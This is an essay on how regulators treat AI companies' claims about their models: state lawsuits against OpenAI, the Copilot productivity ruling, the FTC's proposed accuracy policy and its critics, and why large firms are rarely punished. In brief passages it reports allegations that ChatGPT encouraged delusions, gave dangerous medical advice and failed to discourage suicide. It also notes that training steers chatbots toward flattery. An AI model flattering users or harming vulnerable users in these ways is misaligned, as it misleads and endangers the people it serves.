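No American regulator has yet penalised OpenAI or Anthropic for exaggerating what its models can do. The current disputes are mostly about safety. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the FTC had demanded information from both companies, though a subpoena isn't an accusation. Section 5 of the FTC Act would matter if the FTC found that a company had made claims to customers about its safeguards that its staff knew, or should have known, were untrue.

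Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

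These suits could test the boundary between praise and factual claims. "We care about your safety" is as vague as "powerful", but a statement that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a helpline is specific, and the states could try to disprove it with conversation records. One terrible conversation wouldn't necessarily make that statement deceptive, because a reasonable parent may not take it as a promise that the safeguard never fails. The states would have a stronger case if they found that OpenAI knew the safeguard often failed and didn't disclose it.

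Large companies have also had to change advertisements without paying anything. In 2025 the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews disputed advertising, examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75 percent of people using its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. It concluded that the survey behind the claim measured how productive people felt, not how productive they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply. People can misjudge their own productivity, as in METR's trial, where programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

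In 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its model could invent facts, a problem that affects most people who use chatbots. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

### Whether the FTC should judge accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat AI companies' marketing as a promise about how their models work. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) responded to an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The FTC argues that because AI companies have spent years telling people that their systems try to give the best possible answer, consumers reasonably expect those systems to aim at truth and accuracy. It concludes that a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its model towards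 some other goal, such as an ideological one.

The company's reason for steering the model makes no difference, as PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) points out, so a developer could be liable for obeying a state law. The FTC (2026) names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force companies to alter their models' output. If a developer adjusted a model that ranks loan applicants so that it rejected fewer people from one group, that could be deceptive under the proposal unless the developer told users. But technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically count as violations, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

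The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write for the group that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". To decide whether a company has steered a model away from the truth, officials would need to judge what is true. That is easy for the boiling point of water, but answers about immigration, race or vaccines lead to lawsuits and political campaigns, and the officials work for a president with strong opinions on all three.

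Mike Masnick makes the constitutional argument in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), citing a 2024 Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. He also accuses the FTC of asserting what consumers expect without any evidence. That accusation goes slightly too far, because the agency quotes the companies' own marketing, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). But the marketing doesn't show what people believed, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found that many people use AI without trusting it.

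Others object on narrower grounds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the state laws raise free-speech problems but wants the FTC to use its own powers with restraint. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the agency misunderstands how developers build these systems. This argument has some support, because training already steers chatbots towards flattery as well as accuracy. If undisclosed steering is deception, flattery would be a better target than ideology, because it is far more common and officials could measure it without taking political sides.

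*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank FDD, defends the proposal. It argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue now that people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. A chatbot that secretly favoured its owner's products would be a good example, but the FTC could bring that case under its existing powers, without a general theory of accuracy.

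The proposal may have little practical effect. The law firm BCLP says in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and that this one emphasises disclosure over prohibition. A company could probably protect itself by describing its model's aims more modestly. If the proposal made companies stop implying that their models give the most faithful answer possible, it would do more to counter the idea that models are oracles than to counter any ideology.

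### Who gets punished

Most of the firms that American regulators have punished over AI claims are small. Most of the claims either promised customers an income or advertised a product that didn't exist or that the firm had never tested. An investigator can settle such cases with bank records, one round of testing or a check of where the data came from.

Large developers' exaggerations are harder to challenge legally. Meta's private testing of 27 model versions and OpenAI's bar exam percentile both involved real scores, and the problem was the comparison or what the company left out. Omissions can also be deceptive, but the FTC would have to show that customers cared. Few people probably bought a ChatGPT subscription because of its bar exam percentile.

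Google's 2023 Gemini video looks like a better candidate because there is a precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC against Colgate-Palmolive, whose television advertisement appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper so that it could be shaved immediately. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper could be shaved, but only after soaking for about 80 minutes. The Court held that advertisers can't present a fake demonstration as proof, even when the underlying claim is true. Google's model did recognise the game in the video, but not in the way the video showed. Google could answer that it published its actual prompts, though few viewers would have read them.

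Regulators may bring fewer cases against big companies for reasons other than fear. Large firms employ lawyers who remove risky numbers before an advertisement runs, so they probably break this law less often. They can also afford to fight. PPC Land notes that in March 2026 an appeals court threw out the FTC's in-house order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, in a deceptive advertising case. The FTC has also had only two of its five commissioners. An agency with limited staff will tend to pick cases it can win quickly, whatever its politics.

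The fines are also tiny by industry standards. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in as much as the whole $930,000 Cox settlement about every seven minutes. For a company of that size, the legal costs, bad publicity and years of reporting would hurt more than the payment. Shareholder suits are the exception, because the damages grow with the company's value.

The rules also reward vagueness. Regulators and competitors can test a claim like "wrong on 6 percent of tax questions" but not one like "brilliant at tax", even though the first is much more useful to a customer. In 1971 the FTC began ordering whole industries, starting with car makers, to hand over the evidence behind their advertising claims. It could ask AI developers for the same thing, including how many times they ran each test and how many problems their models failed to solve.
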